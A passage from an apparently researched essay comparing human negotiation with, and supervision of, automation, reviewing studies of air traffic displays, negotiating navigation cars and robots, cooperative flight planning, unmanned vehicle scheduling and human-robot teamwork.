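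A picture works better than a written explanation when time is short. Bakker and colleagues' display updates with the radar every five seconds. An oceanographer planning a dive can wait 30 seconds for an explanation, but in that time two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 knots each would get 5 miles closer, which is the full separation required. Reading and answering the explanation would take even longer. However, the trouble people had with the unexpected aircraft shows that an up-to-date picture is of limited use to someone too busy to study it.

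### When the computer's model is wrong

A least-cost relaxation loosens the limits only as far as necessary, so it leaves no slack. Rich's first offer takes 81 + 39 + 65 = 185 minutes, exactly the extended limit. If a current delays the robot by one minute, the plan fails. According to *Resolving Uncontrollable Conditional Temporal Problems Using Continuous Relaxations*, relaxations calculated without regard to uncertain durations may fail in this way during execution. The remedy is to make the plan work for a range of durations, which took more computing time in the 2,400 test missions.

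On the other hand, a conflict lists the assumptions behind it. If the computer reports that the plan is impossible partly because the trip to the mound takes 30 minutes, a scientist who made the trip in 20 last week can object to that number. This works only when the model is too strict. If the model assumes the trip takes 20 minutes but it really takes 40, the computer may find no conflict, so there is no explanation to check.

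A display is visible whether or not there is a conflict, but it doesn't list its assumptions. In one of Bakker and colleagues' examples, an aircraft can reach the merging point first with a 25-knot wind from the west, but not with the same wind from the east. The display would look just as convincing if the wind data were wrong. It also assumes that aircraft flying straight to the merging point have already started to descend. An aircraft that stays high for longer flies faster over the ground and arrives early, which is dangerous for an aircraft placed in front of it but not for one placed behind.

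Their coloured areas also account for separation only at the merging point. In the same westerly wind, the map showed a usable gap between two aircraft, even though the selected aircraft would have come too close to another one on the way there. The controller had to notice this from the relative-motion line, the element that the two professionals liked least.

People may also be tempted to go right up to a clear boundary. Some participants deliberately let aircraft come closer together with the new display, and one said that it gave them "more confidence to do it tighter". This is efficient if the boundary is accurate, but it uses up the margin for error. Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014), in *Ecological interface design*, were already concerned that such displays could leave less room for ordinary variation in traffic. They developed a measure of how well a planned trajectory withstands random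 disturbances, and calculated it for pairs of crossing aircraft. They propose adding this measure to the display so that controllers can distinguish an option that is safe only if everything goes to plan from one that would remain safe despite a delay.

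## What if human and machine each prefer a different option?

Suppose a car's navigation program scores a right turn highest, while the driver wants to go straight on. Both are possible, so a display of what is possible doesn't resolve the disagreement. Pacaux-Lemoine and Debernard addressed the same problem in air traffic control by proposing a common work space, a shared picture of the situation to which controller and computer both contribute. They distinguished three ways to settle a disagreement that appears there: the two sides can negotiate, one can accept the other's solution, or one can impose its own.

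Acceptance and imposition are easy to program, because the designer decides in advance whose choice counts. For negotiation, the designer needs a rule for how long the machine should keep to its choice before giving way. Control engineers in Karlsruhe have written two such rules and tested them on people. In their driving experiment, drivers lost less time with a negotiating car than when either the driver or the car led. But no car in the experiment told drivers how much time its choice would save.

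### A falling target

In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (2020), Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues let both sides make offers whenever they like, because people don't communicate at fixed intervals. Each side opens with its favourite option. Later offers add options, and neither side can take an offer back. The exchange ends when one side is willing to accept an option the other has already offered.

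Each side privately scores every option from 0 to 1. How low a score it will settle for depends on a target that falls over time:

target(t) = (best score) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/ε))

T is the deadline and ε is the concession rate. The target starts at the side's best score and reaches 0 at the deadline. A side offers its next option once the target has fallen to that option's score. If a side's favourite option scores 1 and ε is 1, it offers an option scoring 0.8 after 20% of the time has passed. If ε is 0.2, it waits until 72% of the time has passed.

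Rothfuß and colleagues simulated one junction, with no human participants. The car's preference depended only on the total time to the destination, and the simulated driver's preference only on the delay at this junction.

| Direction | Time to destination | Delay at this junction | Car's score | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 390 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Straight on | 140 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
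| Right | 80 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The car's score for each direction is the shortest time divided by the time for that direction, so going straight on gets 80/140 = 0.57. The driver's score is 1 minus that direction's share of the total delay, so turning right gets 1 − 40/50 = 0.20.

With ε at 1 for both sides, and time measured as a fraction of the deadline, the round goes like this:

1. At 0, the car offers right and the driver offers straight on.
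2. At 0.20, the driver's target has fallen to 0.80, so the driver adds left. The car scores left at only 0.21 and keeps to its own offer.
3. At 0.43, the car's target has fallen to 0.57, the score for straight on. The driver offered that at the start, so it becomes the joint solution.

In his thesis, Rothfuß proves that such an exchange always ends in agreement by the deadline, provided the two sides never make later offers at exactly the same moment. A designer can secure agreement by giving even the machine's worst option a score above zero. The machine will then have offered every option before time runs out, including the one the person asked for first, so the guarantee holds even if the person never compromises. Rothfuß concedes that people could take advantage of a machine that always gives way in the end, though he adds that this suits current law.

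### Learning how stubborn the driver is

The car can do better if it knows how quickly the driver concedes. It starts with a list of possible drivers, with different concession rates and priorities, and treats them all as equally likely. After each offer, or a period without one, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the drivers who would have done the same at that time. In the example, the driver added left at 0.20. A driver with the same scores but a concession rate of 0.5 would have waited until 0.45, so that rate becomes less likely.

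The car then predicts how the round would end for each concession rate it could adopt itself, and looks for the rate that maximises

(score of the agreed option) × β^(time taken),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes long negotiations less attractive. In the simulation β was 0.8. Settling on straight on at 0.43 is worth 0.57 × 0.8^0.43 = 0.52 to the car. If the car held out, the driver's target would fall to 0.20 at time 0.80 and the driver would offer right, which is worth 1 × 0.8^0.80 = 0.84. Any concession rate below about 0.26 keeps the car from giving way before then. The car moves only part of the way to its best rate while it is still unsure about the driver. In the simulation it became more stubborn, and the two sides agreed on right.

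This result shortens the journey by 60 time units, but the car achieved it by holding out until the driver gave in. It never told the driver about the 60 units, which might have persuaded them immediately. If the driver had seen a lorry blocking the right turn, and the lorry was missing from the car's data, the car would have made the same calculation and held out just as firmly.

The adaptation also rewards drivers for refusing to compromise. Against a driver who will never accept anything but straight on, the car can only get 0.57 × 0.8^t, which is highest when t is 0, so its best response is to give way at once. It holds out against drivers who do compromise, so a driver who noticed this would have an incentive to stop. In the later driving experiment, Rothfuß kept the car's concession rate between 0.1 and 0.5, which limits how early it can give way but doesn't remove the incentive.

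Timing is also an ambiguous signal. If a driver makes no offers for a few seconds because they are watching a cyclist, the car interprets the pause as stubbornness.

### A war of attrition

Rothfuß's second model, the war of attrition, comes from biology. John Maynard Smith proposed it to describe conflicts in which two animals each wait for the other to give up. Waiting has a cost, and the animal that waits longer gets the prize. Rothfuß extends the model to more than two options and to costs that rise faster as time passes.

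Let δ be the difference in score between a side's current offer and its next-best option. Holding out a moment longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × (chance that the other side gives way in that moment) > (extra cost of that moment).

Neither side knows the other's δ, but both know how common differences of each size are. If f is the probability density of these differences and F the probability of a difference no larger than a given size, a side should give way at time

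τ(δ) = c⁻¹( ∫₀^δ x f(x) / (1 − F(x)) dx ).

Here c(t) is the cost that has built up by time t, and c⁻¹ converts a cost back into a time. Suppose all differences between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the cost is t², with the deadline at t = 1. The formula then becomes

τ(δ) = √(−δ − ln(1 − δ)).

A side with a difference of 0.2 gives way at 0.15, while one with a difference of 0.8 gives way at 0.90, so a side with four times as much to lose holds out about six times as long.

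At the junction, the driver loses 0.20 by moving from straight on to left, and so adds left at 0.15. The car loses 0.43 by moving from right to straight on, and accepts straight on at 0.36, before the driver would have offered right at 0.73. The two sides again agree on straight on, slightly earlier than in the first model.

Each new offer starts a new stage, which is why Rothfuß calls this the n-stage war of attrition. When one side gives way, this shows that the other had more at stake, so the side that gave way recalculates its waiting time. To keep the mathematics manageable, Rothfuß assumes that each side treats the current stage as the last. Under that assumption, he proves that neither side can expect to do better by changing how long it waits, but the proof doesn't cover a driver who plans for later offers.

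This model doesn't guarantee an agreement by the deadline, so the designer must also decide whose choice applies if there isn't one. The designer has to invent a penalty for waiting too, since a navigation program loses nothing by delay. Rothfuß suggests a penalty that, at the deadline, roughly equals the difference between the machine's best and worst scores. A lower penalty would make the machine slower to concede, even with the same information about traffic.

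### Do people concede this way?

Rothfuß tested both models on 27 people in the summer of 2020. He had planned to pair them up, but pandemic rules kept them apart, so each received a program by email and negotiated with the program instead. In every round, they saw four buttons worth between 1 and 7 points and had 12 seconds to agree with the program on one of them. They got no points without an agreement. The program had its own hidden scores and conceded at a steady rate. Three people did not try to get the highest scores, which left 24 for the analysis.

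People conceded late. Their average concession rate was about 0.2, and at least five made their second offer only in the last second. In one part of the study, people could give up one or two points to show that a choice was important to them, by double- or triple-clicking. A third did so often, and a quarter never did.

Both models fitted the timing of people's offers well. Across 62 rounds from 16 people, the largest error in a round averaged 0.42 seconds for each model. Rothfuß concludes that both models suitably describe how people concede. The close fit is weak evidence for the war of attrition, because each round contained only two or three concessions and the model had two adjustable parameters to fit them. When Rothfuß fitted one cost curve to all of a person's rounds, the average error rose to 3.6 seconds. With one curve for everybody, it was 4.4 seconds, more than a third of the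 round. The study doesn't show that the model can predict a person's next round.

### Who drives the robot?

The first experiment with a negotiating machine was done with the Extreme Robotics Lab at the University of Birmingham. Ten experienced operators guided a simulated robot through a search-and-rescue scene, and either the operator or the robot's navigation software could be driving at any moment. The operators also had to inspect the area around two victims. This took the robot off its planned route, which the software treated as poor driving.

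In the existing system, either the operator or the software could switch the driving mode at any time, so they sometimes overrode each other repeatedly. In the new system, a request to switch started a negotiation of up to four seconds, in which the software used the falling target but did not learn about the operator.

| Average per run | Overriding | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 238 s | 231 s |
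| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Conflicts, or negotiations that avoided one | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Workload score | 51.7 | 38.8 |

Rothfuß reports no significance tests because the group was small, but he gives each operator's results. The difference in time could easily be chance, since six operators were faster with negotiation, three were slower and one took the same time. The evidence on collisions is stronger. Seven operators had fewer with negotiation, three had the same number and none had more. If the two systems were equally safe, all seven differences would be in the same direction only once in 64 experiments. Twelve of the 18 collisions in the old system happened while the operator and the software were in conflict over control.

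It is less clear that negotiation itself prevented the collisions. The new system also stopped the software from taking over without warning, and just giving the human four seconds' notice and a chance to veto, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, might have prevented the same collisions.

At least four operators commented that they wanted control immediately when they asked for it, but did not want the robot to have the same right. Some wanted the robot to understand that they were searching for something, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate the same point repeatedly. One warned that an operator who is concentrating on the task may not notice that a negotiation has started.

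### Choosing turns in a simulated car

In the larger experiment, 33 participants used a driving simulator to cross a grid of streets as quickly as possible. At each junction, they and the program had nine seconds to agree on a direction. The participants could see the traffic immediately ahead, where a car would delay them by 3.6 seconds and a lorry by 29. The program had information about traffic in the whole grid, but some of what it had about the next junction was false. It had false information at 14 of the 29 junctions where both sides had strong and opposing preferences, so neither side could do well by always insisting on its choice.

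Each participant drove with four versions of the car:

| Version | During the nine seconds | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leads | The car may suggest a direction but doesn't resist | Driver's choice |
| Car leads | The car never gives way | Car's choice |
| Adaptive negotiation | The car concedes as its target falls | Driver's choice |
| War of attrition | The car concedes when waiting stops paying | Car's choice |

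The participants always named a direction first. Rothfuß chose this order to keep them involved, because some people in the earlier study had only reacted to the program's offers. The order also kept the car's offer from anchoring their first choice.

Participants lost significantly less time with both negotiating versions than with either version that had a leader. The two negotiating versions did not differ significantly, even though the driver made the final decision in one and the car did in the other. Participants also found the negotiating versions more satisfying, reliable and intuitive, but less transparent, than the version in which the driver led.

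(Rothfuß shows the delays in a chart without giving averages, and some of his statistics conflict. His test statistic for delay is 72.1 when he compares the versions in two groups and 64.8 when he compares all four separately, but splitting the same data into smaller groups cannot lower this statistic. He also gives a p-value of 0.042 for the difference between the two versions with a leader, then writes that they did not differ significantly. The negotiating versions come out ahead either way.)

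The improvement probably occurred because drivers could infer from the car's persistence how much time its route would save. A negotiating car gave way quickly when little time was at stake and held out when the detour would be long. When the driver led, the car's suggestion looked the same whether it would save 4 seconds or 40 seconds.

If that is the reason, displaying the time saved might have worked better. Driver and car both had the goal of arriving early and disagreed only because they had different information. If the car had displayed "right saves 40 seconds", the driver could have accounted for the lorry missing from the car's data. Rothfuß left out decision support because he thought the choices were too clear for it to help. Rothfuß and colleagues had also argued that showing people all the available information could overload them, which is a fair concern about a map of the whole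 city's traffic but not about three numbers. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows only that negotiating beat two rather crude alternatives.

The satisfaction ratings are also hard to interpret because, after each junction, the screen showed participants how much time they had lost compared with the best choice. Satisfaction tended to fall as this loss grew, with an average correlation of −0.81. Participants may have liked the negotiating cars because they could see they were losing little time, whether or not they enjoyed the negotiation.

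### Advice that matches the person's own

Another way to reduce disagreement is to make the machine solve problems as the person would. Westin, Borst and Hilburn call this match strategic conformance. They recorded how air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, and later showed them some of their own solutions disguised as a computer's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that resolved the conflict differently, but they also rejected some of their own solutions.

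Controllers may have rejected the solutions because they distrusted the computer, or because they would not have chosen the same solution twice. Showing controllers the same solutions labelled as their own would help separate these explanations. Either reason could mislead a machine that learns from refusals. The Karlsruhe program infers from a refusal that the person scores the refused option below their own current offer. If the person objected to the source of the offer, or had changed their mind, the program would learn a preference that the person doesn't have.

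A perfect match would also make the machine's second opinion useless. If the car in Rothfuß's experiment had always chosen as the driver did, they would have driven into every traffic jam that the driver couldn't see.

### Giving without bargaining

Some disagreements over resources may not need negotiation. In *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, a dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Chiou (2016) had people share staff with a software agent. Each side scheduled patients in its own simulated hospital, and a joint score counted the patients treated in both. In negotiated exchange, one side asked for staff and the other accepted or refused. In reciprocal exchange, each side gave staff without first agreeing on terms.

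More staff changed hands under reciprocal exchange than under negotiated exchange, and joint scores were higher. When the agent was cooperative, people gave it more staff under negotiated exchange and gave staff at more useful times under reciprocal exchange.

Chiou tested the two kinds of exchange in separate experiments, and compared negotiated groups of 18 people with reciprocal groups of 25. The agents' pattern of giving also differed between the experiments, so the form of exchange may not explain the whole difference in scores. It is still plausible that bargaining lowers scores, because every request takes time and attention, and a refusal leaves staff idle in one hospital while patients wait in the other.

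This suggests that designers should not turn every transfer between person and machine into a negotiation. Giving freely suits small, frequent transfers that either side can make up for later. Choosing a direction at a junction is different, because the car can take only one. The driver and the car could take turns choosing, which would be fair, but it would not help a driver whose turn came when the car had better information.

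## Does negotiating produce better results than supervising?

Negotiating sometimes produces better results than supervising, though few experiments compare the two directly. In one simulation, operators who revised a computer's schedules found up to 50% more targets than an operator who approved every schedule. In another, four of ten airline pilots who began with a computer's suggestion chose a poor route through storms, compared with one of ten pilots who had to draw their own.

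A fair test would keep the task, algorithm and on-screen information the same, and vary only whether the computer is allowed to propose a different goal and answer objections, as the person is.

The Karlsruhe driving experiment comes closest to comparing negotiating with supervising directly, because the streets and the car's program stayed the same while the rule for settling disagreements changed. The studies of flight planning, unmanned vehicles and robot scheduling also hold the task and the algorithm fixed, but each varies only part of how the person and the automation work together, such as who makes the first proposal. Research on human-guided search mostly compares people helping an algorithm with the algorithm working alone, not with a person supervising it.

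The comparison also depends on the score, which researchers usually fix in advance, such as the number of targets found. A fixed score doesn't capture the benefit when a person discovers during the exchange that something else matters more. Since the case for negotiation rests largely on such discoveries, a fixed score may understate its value. Any gain on such a score must also come from something other than the person's changing preferences.

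### Thirty pilots and four storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three versions of a computer aid for changing an airliner's route in flight. The researchers randomly assigned ten airline pilots to each version and gave all 30 the same four cases. Every version had the same maps, weather data, and program for calculating fuel, time and the best altitudes.

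- With the basic version, pilots drew a route point by point and the computer worked out the details.
- With the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The third had both tools and also opened each case with a suggested route, based on limits of no turbulence and no rain.

The pilot made the final decision in all three versions. The second is most like GraMAD's exchange of requests and offers, and the third adds a computer that makes the opening offer.

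| Pilots out of ten | Drawing only | Drawing and limits | Opening suggestion as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: chose the shorter northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's help was useful in Case 2, where a line of storms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The southern storm looked smaller, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who could only draw routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with more help, 19 went north.

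Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 to expose a weakness in the program, which treated weather forecasts as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with limits of no turbulence and no rain, the program produced an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown together. When the limits allowed light turbulence and light rain, it produced a safer western route. The stricter request led to the more dangerous route because the program did not account for what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

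The pilots who accepted the eastern suggestion had considered alternatives. Nine of the ten in that group worked out routes in more than one direction. Several then rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and went back to the computer's suggestion by default. One of them saw that the turbulence reached 29,000 feet. The aircraft could have flown above it at 33,000 feet, and a pilot in another group dealt with the same stretch by raising the altitude.

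A computer that negotiated might have helped here. When the pilot turned down the western route because of turbulence, it could have replied that a higher altitude on one leg would avoid most of it. The computer answered requests and made an opening offer, but none of the three versions could respond to an objection. The experiment therefore shows a danger of opening offers but doesn't test the rest of a negotiation.

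The evidence for that danger in Case 3 is also weaker than it looks. Five of the twenty pilots in the two groups chose the eastern route, one in one group and four in the other. If the opening suggestion had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. The difference in Case 1 is far too large to be chance, but both the computer's route and the pilots' own routes were reasonable there. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Drawing on the results for both pilots and dispatchers, Smith et al. (1997) conclude in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that an early recommendation can change how people assess the situation as well as which option they choose, and that a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

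Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. They add that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

### Revising the plan for four vehicles

Mary Cummings, Jonathan How and their colleagues at MIT built a simulation in which one person directs two unmanned aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. They divide the work by bidding. Each calculates how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder gets it. The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, but not which vehicle does them.

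The operator can mark an area to search, or drag an extra task into the proposed schedule. The planner then tries to build a new schedule around the request. If there is too little time or fuel, or if other tasks have higher priority, the planner takes the task back out. In this simple exchange, the operator expresses a wish and learns whether it is feasible, but the planner doesn't offer to drop something else to make room.

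In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues compared people who used these tools with a single "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every schedule and never added a search area. Both used the same planner, and the people changed about 30% of its schedules.

| Measure | People who revised plans, compared with the obedient operator |
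|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with a new schedule every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The 50% figure covers only nine of the 31 participants. Cummings and colleagues kept those who had looked at new schedules when the computer prompted them to and had also performed significantly better than the rest. If the other 22 had found no more targets than the obedient operator, the average gain for all 31 would have been at most about 15%. It could have been lower, since operators who ignore the planner can make the whole system perform worse. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) repeats the 50% figure without mentioning the selection.

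The obedient operator is also a poor stand-in for a supervisor, because a supervisor sets goals and vetoes bad plans, and this operator did neither. The comparison shows what skilled people can add to a planner that otherwise runs by itself, but not that they would have added less through ordinary supervision.

The operators mostly added foresight. To keep up with events, the planner looked only four waypoints ahead when it chose a search path, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With eight directions at each waypoint, for example, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 paths of four steps and almost 17 million of eight. The operators could see that a distant corner of the map had gone unsearched and send a vehicle there. This is knowledge about how to reach a goal the researchers had already set, and a faster computer or a better algorithm might supply some of it.

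Tracking a known target required fast, exact calculation. The planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time, so people had little room to improve on it.

### Helping an algorithm search

Another project found that people can improve a search even when the goal never changes. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) surveys eight applications of a toolkit in which people watch an algorithm improve a solution and direct it to the parts that look promising. In *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002), the algorithm was tabu search, which moves repeatedly from one solution to a similar one and temporarily forbids certain moves so that it doesn't keep returning to the same solutions.

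User experiments on four kinds of problem confirmed that human guidance can improve tabu search. People also got better results by guiding tabu search than by guiding an algorithm that tried every possibility within the part of the problem they had chosen. So people could still help a stronger algorithm, at least with the software of 2002.

These results complicate the division of labour that negotiation assumes, in which the computer supplies knowledge of what is feasible and the person supplies preferences. Here both were looking for good solutions to the same well-defined problem, and the person contributed judgement about where to look. The results support close interaction between person and computer, but not the idea that the two need to bargain over the goal, because nobody disputed the goal.

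### How often should the computer ask?

Cummings and colleagues kept nine people in their comparison and left out 22, who are just as informative. In the original experiment, the simulation alerted operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds that a better schedule was available. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that rapid replanning could overload operators and lower the performance of the whole system. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly whenever they chose had more work and got worse results.

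The operators who did best looked at new schedules when the computer prompted them to, but changed those schedules about a third of the time. Disagreement with the computer was associated with poor results when it concerned when to look, but with good results when it concerned the schedule's content.

The cause of this is harder to identify. People chose whether to follow the prompts, and those who followed them tended to have more experience of video games, so they might have done better anyway. Poor performance was also associated with a negative attitude to unmanned aircraft. To isolate the effect of following the prompts, the experimenters would have had to make some people follow them and others ignore them.

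If the timing of prompts causes trouble, one remedy is to let the operator choose it. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) added a dial that set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds. Each of 29 operators completed three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 and 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

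The starting value still had a strong effect. Missions that began with prompts every 30 seconds ended with a median interval of 30 seconds, those that began at 45 seconds ended at 45, and those that began at 120 ended at 68.5. Performance was significantly lower when the prompts started out more frequent. As with the opening offers of optimisation aids, the default had an influence even though operators were free to change it. Part of the reason is that many operators never changed the interval, including 12 of the 29 in the mission that began at 30 seconds.

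The operators were also impatient. Only eight kept the 120-second interval throughout, even though the obedient operator's vehicles in the earlier experiment had searched more of the map when schedules came further apart. Vehicles search in their spare time, and a new schedule every 30 seconds leaves them less of it. People who want to stay involved may therefore interrupt a plan that would have worked better if left to run.

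### Letting the operator change the goal

Most planners score schedules with a formula whose weights designers set in advance. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change that formula during a mission. This is one of the fairer tests, because the scheduler and the mission stayed the same while the operator's control over the goal changed. Of the MIT experiments, it also comes closest to an exchange about preferences.

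Operators who could combine several objectives reported more confidence, had better awareness of the situation and intervened less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

A supporter of supervision can fairly say that the extra control made people feel better without improving their results. A supporter of negotiation can reply that the researchers scored everyone on the same outcomes. An operator who decided that tracking a dangerous target mattered more than finding new ones would have lost points for searching less. To detect a benefit, researchers would have to change the priorities during the mission, such as by ordering operators halfway through to protect a convoy, and change the scoring to match. Better awareness could then matter, even if it made no difference to the total score in a routine mission.

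### Workers who would rather not decide

Factory workers may not want any say in the schedule. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), Matthew Gombolay, Julie Shah and colleagues at MIT studied teams of two people and a robot that fetched and assembled parts. In one version, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything.

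The robot allocated the work better than people did, and people preferred to let it. They seemed to value being on an efficient team more than controlling it. When participants assigned the work in a team with a robot, they tended to give themselves too large a share.

A related experiment by Gombolay, Shah and a colleague studied the effect of having a robot take account of which tasks people like. People preferred working with such a robot, but might not if following their preferences slowed the team down. Following a stated preference can therefore give people a result they like less, because they also care about speed, which nobody asked them about.

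This is an argument against simply obeying preferences, but it doesn't rule out negotiating over them. A worker who asks to do the assembly may not know that this will delay the team by ten minutes. A negotiating scheduler would report the delay, and the worker could then keep or drop the request. In the version where participants chose their own tasks, they and the robot divided authority. The robot arranged the remaining work around their choice and didn't tell them how much delay it would cause.

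The result is still evidence against making negotiation the default. The team's one main goal was to finish quickly, and a program could calculate how. Asking the workers to discuss each assignment would have taken up their time to reach a schedule that most of them were happy to accept unseen.

### Does negotiating preserve the person's knowledge?

Supervising automation can leave operators poorly prepared to take over, a well-known weakness that short experiments tend to miss. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who control the process by hand build this picture as they work, but those who have only been watching must build it during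 the emergency. The situations the automation can't handle are also likely to be unusual, so operators need more skill than before and have had less chance to develop it.

Supervisors have to keep watching, and according to Cummings, people find it very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. However, in Hart's (2010) *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, operators did not necessarily perform worse on long missions with little to do. These missions used the same kind of automated planner, which could continue the search while the operator was idle. This makes Bainbridge's problem less urgent for such a system but doesn't remove it, because Bainbridge was concerned with the moment when the automation can no longer continue.

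Negotiation might help because it gives the person something to do besides watching. The flight-planning experiment suggests that the kind of activity matters more than the amount. In Case 1, the ten pilots who drew their own route had to zoom in on the point where the route could turn south towards the destination, and there they could see how close the turn would take them to the storm. Several asked what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast, and six chose a more cautious route. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map, thought it looked fine and moved on.

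Pilots who set limits and then received an offer were negotiating in a simple sense, but they missed as much of the detail as pilots who began with a suggestion. In Case 3, only one of the ten pilots in the limits group looked at the winds, compared with five in each of the other groups. The overall differences in what pilots looked at could have been due to chance, but they give no sign that setting limits kept pilots better informed.

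Wierzbicki's model of the office would lead us to expect this. A boss can spend years setting targets and sending plans back without learning how the staff draw them up. If the staff all fell ill, the boss would be good at judging which plan to prefer but would have little idea how to make one. Similarly, an operator who negotiates over pressure and temperature practises judging trade-offs, but not holding a reactor steady by hand.

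Negotiation probably does more to keep the person aware of the current situation. When a planner reports which request it can't meet, and why, the operator learns something about the current fuel or traffic. The MIT operators who could change several objectives had better awareness, and Gombolay's group found in a later series of experiments that people knew less about what their team was doing as the robot took over more of the scheduling. Neither result shows that people could take over successfully if the computer failed. To test that, researchers could have one group supervise the system and another negotiate with it for several weeks, then switch the computer off without warning.

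Even then, occasional manual practice might work better than either negotiating or supervising. The pilots who drew their routes did better because they did part of the planning themselves, and a supervisor could do that on every tenth flight.

### When is each relation better?

Most obviously, negotiating is worthwhile only if the person has time to understand an offer before it is out of date. Even the nine best MIT operators searched less of the map when they received a new schedule every 30 seconds than when they received one every 120 seconds. When decisions come too fast for people to consider, people can negotiate the priorities and limits beforehand and supervise during the operation. Sheridan's 1988 account is similar, with objectives set off-line and monitoring done on-line.

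Negotiation is also more useful when goals conflict. In Case 4, an isolated storm near Dallas was drifting slowly towards the northern route. The southern route avoided the risk but used 368 pounds more fuel, about 2%, and took three minutes longer. Pilots disagreed about which route to take, whichever version they used, and Layton and colleagues found no objective way to decide who was right. A computer that picked the shorter northern route for everyone would have overruled the third of the pilots who thought the safety margin was worth the extra fuel. When everyone agrees on a single measurable goal, such as tracking a target or assembling parts quickly, the person has much less to contribute and supervision takes less effort.

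The quality of the computer's model has a less straightforward effect. A poor model gives the person more to correct, which seems to favour negotiation, but it also makes the computer's offers more misleading. The flight-planning results allow a rough calculation. In Case 2, the opening suggestion eliminated a 40% chance of losing 8 minutes, which is worth 3.2 minutes per flight on average. In Case 3, it raised the chance of a poor route from 10% to 40%. Suppose that one storm in 20 is like Case 3 and the rest are like Case 2. Opening suggestions are then worthwhile as long as

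0.95 × 3.2 > 0.05 × 0.30 × C,

where C is the harm from the poor route, expressed in minutes of delay. This holds if C is below about 200 minutes. Many passengers would accept a delay of over three hours to avoid flying between two severe thunderstorms, so the suggestions could do more harm than good even if they were right 19 times out of 20. With ten pilots in each group, the percentages are very uncertain, but the calculation shows why a program's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it should make the opening offer.

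When a model is unreliable in ways its designers can't predict, it can help to have the person propose a plan first and the computer then check it for fuel, time and conflicts. This kept nine of ten pilots off the eastern route, though one of them flew all the way round the storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed. The computer might have prevented that too if it had suggested an alternative that used less fuel.

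Cummings makes a related distinction between types of task. Keeping an aircraft steady is a skill-based task with reliable sensors and quick feedback, and automation usually does it better alone. Route planning follows rules, but bad weather or an accident can upset the plan, so Cummings sees a significant opportunity for people and computers to reach a better solution together. Cummings also expects much from collaboration on tasks that require knowledge and judgement, such as medical decisions. Some of Cummings's 2014 examples of what computers cannot do, such as recognising objects in pictures, are now out of date. The distinction between low and high uncertainty has held up better, because a more capable program can still have the wrong forecast.

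The number of machines per person limits how much negotiation is possible. According to Cummings and colleagues, earlier research found that performance can drop significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. If each machine needs a 20-second exchange every two minutes, it takes up 17% of the operator's time, so four machines take up 67% and a fifth pushes the total past 70%. If each machine needs only a two-second approval every two minutes, the same person could handle about 40.

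The MIT operators avoided this problem because they dealt with one planner for all four vehicles. They were busy 44% of the time, and a fifth vehicle would not have given them another planner to deal with. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, and the operators negotiated only over which tasks were worth doing.

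## Can a language model take the computer's side of the exchange?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the computer's side, but they do it more reliably when other software works out what is possible. In the simpler design, the language model both talks with the person and judges what is feasible. In the alternative, it only translates the person's wishes into constraints, and a program called a solver determines what is feasible by searching for solutions that satisfy them. A solver prevents many impossible plans, but it can't detect when the language model has misunderstood the person.

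### A language model working alone

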